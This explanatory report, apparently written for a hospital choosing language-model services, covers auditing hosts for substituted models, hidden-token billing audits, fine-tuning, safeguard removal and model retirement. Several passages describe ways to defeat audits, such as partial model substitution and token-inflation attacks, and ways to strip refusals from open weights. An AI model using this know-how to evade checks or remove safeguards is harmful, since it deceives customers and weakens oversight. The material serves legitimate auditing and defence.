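According to the current version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic restricts this work because it worries about speeding up other developers who may not have adequate safeguards. Willison (2026) reproduces its separate reason for hiding the restriction in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to be robust against people probing it for a way around. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests.

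Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. As a result, he said, the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal.

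Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Its applications now sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The API blocked flagged requests and returned a reason. API customers could choose to have another model answer automatically, in which case the response recorded the switch. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes similar refusals for newer models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each of which includes the policy area that the request touched.

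The hospital doesn't develop language models, but Fable 5 had similar safeguards for biology and chemistry, which could mistake notes about a rare infection or a pesticide poisoning for a dangerous request. A different model might then write that patient's letter. The hospital should save the name of the model that wrote each draft alongside it. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the institute's testing software, Inspect, already records the model's name for fallbacks on Anthropic's own API.

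Companies that host open-weight models may change them to cut costs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host can save memory and computation by storing the weights with fewer bits. It might also switch to another version of a model at busy times. The loss of quality varies between models. In the paper's tests, Llama 3 70B solved about 36% of a set of competition mathematics problems with either its original weights or 8-bit ones, while the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20% to 15% with 8-bit weights.

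Many hosts disclose this compression. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter.

| Precision the service advertised | Number of services |
|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 4 |
| 8 bits | 15 |
| 4 bits | 8 |
| Not stated | 10 |

A host that advertises 4-bit weights isn't deceiving anyone, but the hospital should check the precision before it compares prices. The ten services that didn't state their precision may well run the model at full precision. However, Mei and colleagues cite studies that documented deceptive claims about models by commercial gateways, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models.

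### How many answers a comparison takes

The obvious ways to check which model a service runs don't work well. One is to ask the model. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or developer but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also tell a model to claim another identity. Another is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and check whether its answers match those from a local copy. On 100 questions, the answers from hosted services never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models, probably because software and graphics cards differ slightly in how they calculate.

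A tester therefore has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the hospital writes fictional notes about a paused drug and asks for a one-word status with reasoning turned off. The true model answers "paused" 60% of the time and "stopped" 40%, while a cheaper substitute gives each answer half the time. Let p be 0.6, q be 0.5 and m their average, 0.55. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs this many answers from each model:

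n = (1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)² ≈ 390

That makes about 780 answers in all. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights, it can read the 60% directly from the model's probabilities, as in the earlier warfarin example. Only the service's answers then vary by chance, and the formula becomes

n = (1.96 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)² ≈ 190

Having the weights thus cuts the number of answers the hospital has to generate by three quarters.

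A host can make the substitute much harder to detect by using it for only some requests. If it did so for one in ten, the share of "paused" answers would fall only from 60% to 59%, and the hospital would need about 18,900 answers to notice. An honest host could also appear to be cheating if it didn't disclose its temperature setting. With the same weights at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, the model would answer "paused" 64% of the time.

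### Tests for substituted models

Model equality testing compares whole passages of text. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. From these counts comes a measure of the difference between the two sets of answers:

difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

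Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see how large the result could get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates it each time. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced the method in 2024, found that 11 of 31 hosted versions of Llama models produced text measurably different from that produced by the weights Meta had published.

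Cai and colleagues showed that a host could easily evade this test. When a simulated host used an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for a fifth of its requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest host. Even a reputable host's software can make its text differ considerably from the reference, so a positive result doesn't prove substitution.

Cai and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the models' writing did no better at detecting compressed models, and was right only about half the time. In earlier research, such classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

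Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service. Their test works as follows:

1. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service.
2. The tester's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The copy scores every answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens usually come.
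4. The tester notes where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones for that prompt.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answers are equally likely to fall at any rank. A substitute's answers tend to bunch at some ranks, and a standard statistical test measures the bunching. Because the prompts look like normal use and never repeat, a host would struggle to recognise the test and switch to the true model. Generating the 10,000 local answers, at 30 tokens each, would take about five minutes on the hospital's card at the 1,000 tokens a second assumed earlier.

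The method partly detects heavy compression but largely misses light compression. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a compressed model from none to all and averaged the detection rate. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions of three small models and 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 5% by chance. The method detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules much more often, at 86% to 90%.

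They also tested real hosts. Llama 3.2 3B differed from the reference in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. Gemma 2 9B at Nebius differed in only 31%, which they did not count as a significant difference. These figures don't show what the two hosts had changed, and a different setting or software version could have the same effect as compression.

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by a team at TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such honest differences. It starts from the surprise of each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the tester's own copy gives it. In the earlier example, "stopped" had a probability of 71% and a surprise of 0.3, while "doubled" had a probability of 0.1% and a surprise of 6.9. For each answer, the tester adds up how far the surprise of its tokens exceeds what the model itself would produce on average, and divides by the usual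 variation:

z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ v)

Here s is the surprise of a token, H is the average surprise expected at that position, and v is its variance. An answer with a high z contains tokens that the claimed model would rarely produce.

The next step removes the effect of the host's settings. A higher temperature, a penalty for repeating words or added standing instructions tends to shift all the answers together. The tester recalculates z at many temperatures and picks the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. Answers from a substitute model usually still stand out. The tester counts the answers with a z above 3 and compares the count with a limit found by running the true model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 5 in 200.

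An audit takes 200 requests, under 16 cents in API charges and two to eight minutes on one graphics card. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights and has to work out the limit once for each model. Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that had no known unusual settings and advertised at least 8-bit weights or stated no precision. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. The team also simulated hosts that replaced 10% of their answers, using six substitute models, and caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

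The results for longer answers from a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B show where the method is weak.

| Substitute used for 10% of requests | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from Qwen's own platform | 0% |

Audits easily detect a model from another developer, but they may miss the previous version of the same model. At least 93% of audits missed it on Qwen's own platform, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. The hospital could repeat the audit on the outside host. If each audit has a 69% chance of detecting the previous version, four independent audits have a 99% chance of detecting it at least once. Audits of this kind gave false alarms at most 0.2% of the time for each honest Qwen host.

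*API-TAIL* isn't a test for compression. It flagged the eight services that advertised 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers and in zero to 53% of audits with long ones, though several of those services also ignored the temperature setting, which may explain some of the alarms. The team also reports that the two older methods, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never caught a host that replaced 10% of its answers. The team adapted those methods itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

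If the hospital rented Qwen3.8-27B, it could audit the service with two days of its own letters, so the host would have no special test to recognise. The hospital would need to turn reasoning off or have the host return the full reasoning trace, because the probabilities also depend on the trace. For Kimi K3, it would also have to rent about 24 cards. Five hours at $2 per card per hour would cost $240, which is reasonable before signing a long contract, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model of that size.

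Some hosts return token probabilities, which makes checking easier. Cai and colleagues consider checking these probabilities the strongest test that uses only software, because it can reveal even slight compression of the model. In March 2025, five of the eight services they listed for open-weight models returned at least some probabilities. A host could still defeat the check by running the advertised model whenever it suspected a test.

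### Closed models have no reference copy

Customers can't use any of these methods to confirm that a service is running Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because they have no trusted copy to compare it with. They can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. The hospital could collect 390 answers to its question about the paused drug on the day it signs the contract and another 390 three months later. At Fable 5.2's prices, with 1,000 tokens of notes and 500 tokens of output per answer, each round would cost about $11.

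If the share of "paused" fell from 60% to 50%, something had probably changed. The cause could be a different model, a new safeguard or an adjusted setting, and only the supplier could say which. The comparison would miss a cheaper model that the supplier had used from the first day, because the two rounds would match. The hospital also couldn't repeat the comparison after the supplier retired the version.

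The hospital should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year. Repeating the test after each alarm would rule out most of the false ones. If the second test also raised an alarm, the hospital could send the supplier the two sets of answers.

Such a test would almost certainly miss narrow changes. Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, so 200 random requests would have had only a 6% chance of including an affected answer. A laboratory working on training language models would have encountered the safeguard far more often, but would still have needed an unweakened copy of the model to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Users learned about the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it.

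### Hardware that attests to the model

Secure hardware can replace statistical evidence with a signed statement of what ran. Engineers call the protected part of a chip a trusted execution environment. A host could use it to run an open-weight model in four steps:

1. The host loads the software and weights into the protected area, where its own staff can't read or change them.
2. The system calculates a hash of what it has loaded. This is a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes.
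3. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The hospital's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the one for the published model and sends the notes over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

This also keeps the notes private from the host. It shows whether the model has been compressed, because a 4-bit copy has a different hash from the original. For that comparison, the hospital would need a trustworthy hash of the exact version it had agreed to use.

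The protection slows the service only a little. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 card with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the card's total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and the first token arrived after 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. Hosts care most about the result with many requests, because they serve many customers at once and charge by the token.

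NVIDIA builds the feature into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. By 2025, Microsoft and Google were renting out protected machines with H100 cards, and smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems were running open-weight models on protected hardware and letting customers check the signatures. Apple uses a similar system with its own chips for the AI features on its phones. Cai and colleagues see supplier adoption as the main obstacle, since a host has to set up special hardware and software and choose to offer the proof. A customer who rents a protected machine still needs a signed hash that covers the weights and the software that runs them.

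The hospital would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The host would also have to run software that outsiders can inspect, because a program inside the protected area could still add instructions to the prompt or send some requests elsewhere.

A closed developer could offer attestation without publishing its weights. If Anthropic published only the hash of a model, the hospital could prove to a regulator that the same weights had written every letter, even though the hospital couldn't examine them. That would be much stronger evidence than the model name in an API response.

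### Auditing the count of hidden tokens

A service could run the model it advertises and still bill for the wrong number of tokens. Developers of closed models hide reasoning traces, mainly to prevent distillation, but charge for every token in them. Suppose a model costs $15 per million output tokens and writes a 400-token letter after 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. The table shows what happens if the service overstates the number of reasoning tokens by 50%.

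| | True count | Hidden tokens overstated by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tokens | 400 | 400 |
| Hidden tokens | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Cost of the letter | 9.6 cents | 14.1 cents |

The hospital would receive the same letter in both cases. At 100 letters a day, it would overpay by about $1,640 a year. It can count the visible tokens at least roughly, but they make up only 6% of the true total.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) describes an audit that doesn't reveal the whole trace. The supplier divides the trace into blocks and converts each block and each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It hashes these lists, combines the hashes pair by pair until one remains, and gives that final hash to an independent auditor. This commits the supplier to that trace, because any later change would alter the final hash.

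When a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a random sample of the embeddings and checks that they fit the final hash. This catches a supplier that inflates only the reported token count. To catch one that pads the trace with filler, the auditor uses two small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

In tests with simulated padding, *CoIn* detected up to 94.7% of inflated traces. It reached that figure when the supplier had added three fake tokens for every real one, which would turn the hospital's 6,000 hidden tokens into 24,000. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1%. The audit also needs the supplier's cooperation. It sometimes flags an accurate count, and the supplier then has to show the customer the original reasoning.

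*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by several members of the same team, describes PALACE, an audit that estimates the length of the hidden trace from the prompt and the answer. It uses small language models trained on questions, answers and the true lengths of the traces. A model with 3 billion weights came within 33% of the true count for 87% of general questions but only 59% of medical ones, so an estimate for a single letter would be weak evidence of overbilling. Errors partly cancel over many requests. The model's estimate of the total for the medical questions was off by about 14%, so a 50% overcount across a month of letters should be noticeable.

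That assumes the supplier doesn't try to mislead the auditor. PALACE learns from examples that the supplier provides, since nobody else has the hidden traces. In *Token Inflation* (May 2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues showed that this kind of dependence can defeat an audit. They acted as a dishonest supplier against *CoIn*, PALACE and a third audit, which was designed for services that show the full trace.

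Attacks on *CoIn* inflated the count of hidden tokens by an average of 1,469% without detection, enough to turn an honest $100 bill into one for $1,569. The audit checks whether reasoning looks relevant, but the model may not have written that reasoning for the request. Attacks on *PALACE* could raise the auditor's own estimate by an average of 247% in targeted cases, so a bill inflated to match would have looked normal.

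The third audit failed even though the customer could read the reasoning. A model can produce the same text with different numbers of tokens. For example, it can write "warfarin" as one token or several. The audit therefore compares each reported count with an estimate and adds up the evidence over many requests. The simulated supplier overstated some counts and slightly understated others, which let it charge for 50.85% more tokens in total while staying below the alarm threshold.

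A customer could probably have caught this scheme by checking individual bills, since the largest overstatements came to 10,000 tokens on a single request. Developers publish the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with open-weight models, so anyone can recount the tokens in a trace unless it is hidden. The supplier could reply that the model had split its words unusually, but that would hardly explain a difference of 10,000 tokens.

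None of this research shows that a real supplier has overcharged for hidden tokens. Hoque and colleagues simulated all their cases and accused no company. But their results mean that a supplier could pass this kind of audit and still be overcharging, and that customers would find overcharging very hard to prove. By contrast, studies have documented real gateways deceptively substituting models.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable count has to come from evidence the supplier doesn't control. Secure hardware could count the tokens and sign a receipt. A protected counter would be enough for visible text, but with hidden reasoning the hardware would have to attest to the whole computation, because a supplier could otherwise feed padded text to the counter. Mathematical proofs of a computation could provide the same evidence without special chips, but they are still very slow for large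 models.

For now, the hospital can limit its losses by using an API that lets customers cap the output tokens, including hidden ones, for each request. Several do. A limit of 8,000 would keep the output cost of the example letter to at most 12 cents. If a letter needed more reasoning than that, the service would stop before finishing it, and the hospital would have to pay for a second attempt.

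## Changing a model and keeping the version you depend on

A hospital that has tested a model may want to fix specific faults, such as listing paused drugs as stopped or writing letters twice as long as family doctors want. Whether the hospital holds the weights determines which repairs it can make and whether the repaired model will still be available next year.

### Ways of changing a model

| Method | What it changes | Closed services, December 2026 |
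|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | The text the model receives and how the software draws tokens | Instructions yes, temperature less and less |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The supplier's copy of the model | Google offers it, while OpenAI is closing its service |
| LoRA on the hospital's own machine | A small correction added to the weights | No |
| Full retraining | All the weights | No |
| Steering | The activations, while the model runs | No |

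New instructions are the cheapest change, and one sentence about paused drugs may be enough to prevent the warfarin mistake. Sending 500 tokens of instructions with each of the hospital's 100 daily letters would cost 40 cents a day at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. Instructions can also include the current dosing guideline, which helps if the model learned an old one. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, especially one in a long list.

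Customers of closed services have been losing the settings that control how a model chooses tokens. In July 2026, Google deprecated temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the most likely tokens. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists all three as removed from the October version of its API, which returns an error if a request includes them. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. Customers can ask for consistent wording in a prompt, but this can't make the choice of tokens less random. A hospital that runs its own model can still lower the temperature so that the same notes produce more similar letters.

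Hosted fine-tuning changes a model more deeply, and the customer can choose how many times training goes through the examples. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Five hundred examples of 6,600 tokens each, used three times, come to about 10 million training tokens, so training costs about $10 for every dollar the supplier charges per million tokens.

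A hospital that wants to fine-tune a closed model now has few to choose from. OpenAI stopped offering fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, but it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could use the result for little more than a week. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money had been wasted.

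Google is slowly moving the other way. Its simpler API lost its last tunable model in May 2025, leaving tuning available only through Google Cloud, according to *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer whose service ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro faced the model's retirement in June 2026, with no Gemini 3 model to tune as a replacement. Google later postponed the retirement to October at the earliest. Tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

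In 2024, Anthropic let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic retired the model from its platforms in April 2026, but Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Bedrock. A hospital that wanted a tuned Claude would have to ask both companies what they currently offer.

With downloaded weights, the hospital can do the training itself, usually with LoRA. A layer's weights form large tables called matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

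W′ = W + B A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 correction, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, so together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. A reduces the 4,096 activations entering the layer to 16 numbers, and B converts those into 4,096 outputs. The correction can therefore respond to only 16 patterns in the input at each matrix, which is often enough to teach a model a format or a habit.

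Llama 2 7B has four matrices of this size in the attention part of each of its 32 layers. The corrections to all 128 matrices contain 16.8 million weights, about as many as a single original matrix, and take up 34 megabytes. The hospital could keep one set of corrections for ordinary discharge letters and another for the refugee clinic, and load whichever it needed.

Training on 2,000 old letters three times means processing about 40 million tokens. Each token takes roughly six operations per weight, so Qwen3.8-27B would need about 6.4 × 10^18 operations. A graphics card that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in four and a half hours, for about $9. The programmer's time and the doctors' time choosing good letters would cost far more.

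Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the software has to store more numbers for each one, typically 16 bytes in all. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs 432 gigabytes, or at least six 80-gigabyte cards, compared with one for LoRA. Kimi K3 would need 560 cards. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that LoRA costs less and needs less data, but that full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA usually improved programming and mathematics less than full fine-tuning did, but that it preserved more of the model's other abilities. A hospital that wants better letters from an already competent model therefore has little reason to start with full fine-tuning.

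Neither method reliably replaces what a model learned in its original training. Casper and colleagues point out that models acquire most of their core knowledge then, and that this knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially modify afterwards. If the model learned a withdrawn dose from thousands of web pages, 2,000 good letters may not remove it. Repeating the original training with corrected data would remove it, but this requires a fully open model. At the same speed and $2 per card per hour, training a model with 32 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens would cost about $1.6 million.

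Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The programmer can take the difference between the average activations for paused and stopped drugs, already calculated for the probe, as a direction, v, which the software can add at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the model harder towards "paused". Steering needs no training, and the programmer can switch it off at once, but it can also affect answers it wasn't meant to change. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. A hospital that steered every letter towards "paused" would probably start to see the word used for drugs that a doctor had stopped for good. It could limit the steering to notes without a restart order, but a plain instruction is easier to check. Closed suppliers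 don't let customers steer their models, though Anthropic listed steering among the hidden safeguards it planned for Claude Fable 5.

### Testing what a change cost

Training that improves the letters can worsen other behavior that the examples don't cover. The hospital therefore needs to set aside some past stays before training and run both the original and altered models on the notes from those stays. It also needs to test behavior it hopes hasn't changed. These results are invented.

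| Test | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the hospital's preferred format | 110 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Letters with a wrong or missing drug change | 24 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| Questions to the doctor when an order is missing | 81 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Hidden instructions in referral letters obeyed | 3 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| General medical questions answered correctly | 431 of 500 | 427 of 500 |

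Half as many letters now contain drug errors, but some of those errors are new. Suppose the tuned model corrected 18 of the faulty letters and introduced errors in 6 that had been right. If tuning had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. A pharmacist should still read the six letters with new errors, since one dangerous dose could do more harm than a dozen omitted vitamins.

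The third row is the most worrying, and the training examples explain it. Doctors settle any doubts before signing a letter, so the finished letters contain no questions. A model trained on them learns to fill in missing information where it used to ask. The hospital's training has improved the format but made the warfarin mistake more likely. The hospital could add a few hundred examples in which an order is missing and the correct output is a question, then train again.

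The change in the fourth row could be due to chance. The hospital would need to run about 250 tests on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 9%. It should run them, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless, as research cited by Casper and colleagues found. The old letters don't include reasoning traces, so a model tuned on them may also learn to skip its reasoning, which would leave the hospital less to examine when the model makes a mistake.

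A customer of hosted fine-tuning can run most of the same tests through the API. Google can also evaluate a tuned model automatically, and its sample configuration scores fluency. A letter with the wrong dose can still be fluent, so the hospital has to write its own tests. It should also keep them on its own machines, because a provider can withdraw its testing tool. OpenAI scheduled its hosted tool to shut down on 30 November 2026.

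### Removing restrictions and safeguards

Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political restrictions and published the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. Experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and Perplexity trained a classifier to find questions about them among prompts that its users had agreed to share. The company paired the resulting prompts, about 40,000 in several languages, with factual answers that included reasoning, and trained R1 on the pairs.

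Perplexity then tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human reviewers and other models as judges, and reported that the model answered them without R1's evasions. The company also reported that R1 1776 matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning tests. Perplexity had an incentive to present its work favourably, but it published the weights, so others could check its claims.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that a model avoids. They wrote the start of the model's answer and let it continue. A version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights did not give refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but a compressed copy did. The retraining had apparently suppressed these refusals without removing them, and the small rounding errors of compression were enough to bring them back. A hospital that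 retrains a model for its refugee clinic should therefore repeat its tests on the exact compressed file it will run.

The same freedom lets people remove safeguards against harmful requests. Anyone who controls the software can trivially disable filters that run alongside a model, as Casper and colleagues note, and further training can undo refusals that are part of the weights. They report that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models in this way. Hosted fine-tuning of closed models can be abused similarly, but the supplier can inspect the training examples and close the account.

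One defence is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A user can retrain a model to stop refusing, but it still can't explain what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this with text relevant to biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training and didn't harm the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted relearning the missing material even when trained on up to 300 million tokens of it. However, they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

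Results elsewhere are mixed. Filtering was ineffective in a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to limit general tendencies such as toxicity, or knowledge of narrow scientific topics. Nobody knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filters also discard harmless documents, so a hospital should check that a filtered model can still answer questions about rare infections well enough.

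Other researchers train the finished model to resist later changes. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such methods and found that small changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat them. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removing them more laborious. Developers also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than 3 million downloads a month.

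The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake for everyone at once. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The same control lets developers withdraw versions that customers want to keep.

### How long a closed version lasts

Suppliers usually give each version of a model its own name, often with a date. A request for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 goes to that version as long as OpenAI offers it. A shorter name can be an alias, which the supplier can point at a new version without any change to the customer's software. In 2026, for instance, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest first at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and then at Gemini 3.5 Flash. The hospital should always request a fixed version, because its tests apply only to the version it tested.

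Even a fixed version eventually disappears. The suppliers' promises and practice differ considerably.

| Supplier | Notice | Recent example | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, shuts down 11 December | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, retires 22 January 2027 | Fail |
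| Google's Gemini API | Two weeks in this example | Gemini 4 Argon: announced 1 December 2026, changes on 15 December | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI's promise of notice has exceptions. The company can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons, and it may give only two weeks' notice for previews. It announced the end of the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on 14 October 2026 with three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models. The announcement gave no reason.

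Anthropic gives less notice, but it also publishes tentative retirement dates at least a year after each new model's release. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, should remain available until at least 9 November 2027. These dates apply to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon's Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own dates, and customers there may not get a warning email from Anthropic.

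Google's schedule can be much shorter. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. By 8 October, eight weeks later, it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud still listed 3.7 Flash in November, so how long customers could use the model depended on which of Google's two services they chose. In notices collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google warns that Gemini 4 Carbon may use more reasoning tokens than Argon, which would raise the cost and waiting time even though the price per token is the same.

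Google's redirection is more convenient for customers than an error, but more dangerous for this hospital. If requests fail, the doctors write that day's letters themselves and someone calls the supplier. If Google redirects the requests, the hospital keeps getting letters, but from a model it has never tested. Google announces these changes, so a customer who follows the announcements won't be surprised. The hospital's software should still check the model name in each response and stop if it changes.

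Moving to a replacement takes work. Google Cloud warns that it is hard to predict how behaviour will change without testing prompts on the new version. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* directed GPT-5 customers to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A hospital that had already started moving to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to test again on GPT-6.1 Sol.

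Moving is harder with a tuned model because its correction works only with the weights it was trained on. The hospital has to tune the replacement from the beginning, if the supplier allows tuning at all. Google Cloud also blocks new tuning of a model a month before retiring it. The hospital can still take its examples and tests to another supplier.

A provider can withdraw a model from some customers while keeping it available to others. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes users who had treated GPT-4o as a therapist, friend or partner.

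The reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 with two weeks' notice, according to evln-news' *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-4o and Legacy Models After Two-Week Notice*, which reports that its use had fallen to 0.1%. Customers of the API kept it longer:

| Version of GPT-4o | Last available |
|---|---|
| In ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 17 February 2026 |
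| May 2024 version in the API | 23 October 2026 |
| August and November 2024 versions in the API | 14 January 2027 |

A hospital using the August 2024 version through the API could have kept using it for eleven months longer than a doctor using ChatGPT. It may also be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI after the shutdown, though OpenAI promises this only for some cases. A government can end access before a scheduled shutdown, as when Anthropic had to withdraw two Claude models in June 2026.

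A model's retirement also limits what the hospital can prove. If a patient complains three years after discharge that a letter left out a drug, the hospital may have the notes, the instructions, the draft and the name of the model, but it can no longer run that model to see how often it makes the mistake. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models and hopes to make them available again one day, but the hospital can't use them until then.

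Quality can fall even while a version's name stays the same. After users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse, the company traced the problem to three changes in the tool and published a postmortem in April 2026. To get faster and shorter answers, it had lowered the default reasoning effort and told the model to write more briefly. A bug had also kept deleting earlier reasoning from some conversations. Anthropic reversed the changes once it understood their effects, and it found that the API was unaffected. A doctor using a supplier's application is exposed to this kind of change, which a hospital can avoid by calling the API with its own instructions and settings.

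### Keeping open weights unchanged

A downloaded model has no retirement date. The hospital can prove that its copy hasn't changed with a checksum, the same kind of hash that secure hardware signs. It works as follows:

1. After the download, a program reads every byte of the weights file and calculates a string of 64 characters with a standard method called SHA-256.
2. The hospital compares the string with the one published for that file, which shows that the download is complete and that nobody altered it on the way.
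3. It stores the string somewhere that the people who manage the model can't edit.
4. It repeats the calculation whenever the model starts, and records the string with each letter.

An altered file has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of producing the same string by accident. At a gigabyte per second, the check takes less than a minute for Qwen3.8-27B and about 24 minutes for Alibaba's largest open model.

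The hospital needs checksums for the weights, any LoRA correction, the tokenizer and the template that combines instructions and notes into one text, because a change to any of these can change the letters. A matching checksum does not measure quality. If the developer's file already contained a backdoor when it was downloaded, the checksum will still match.

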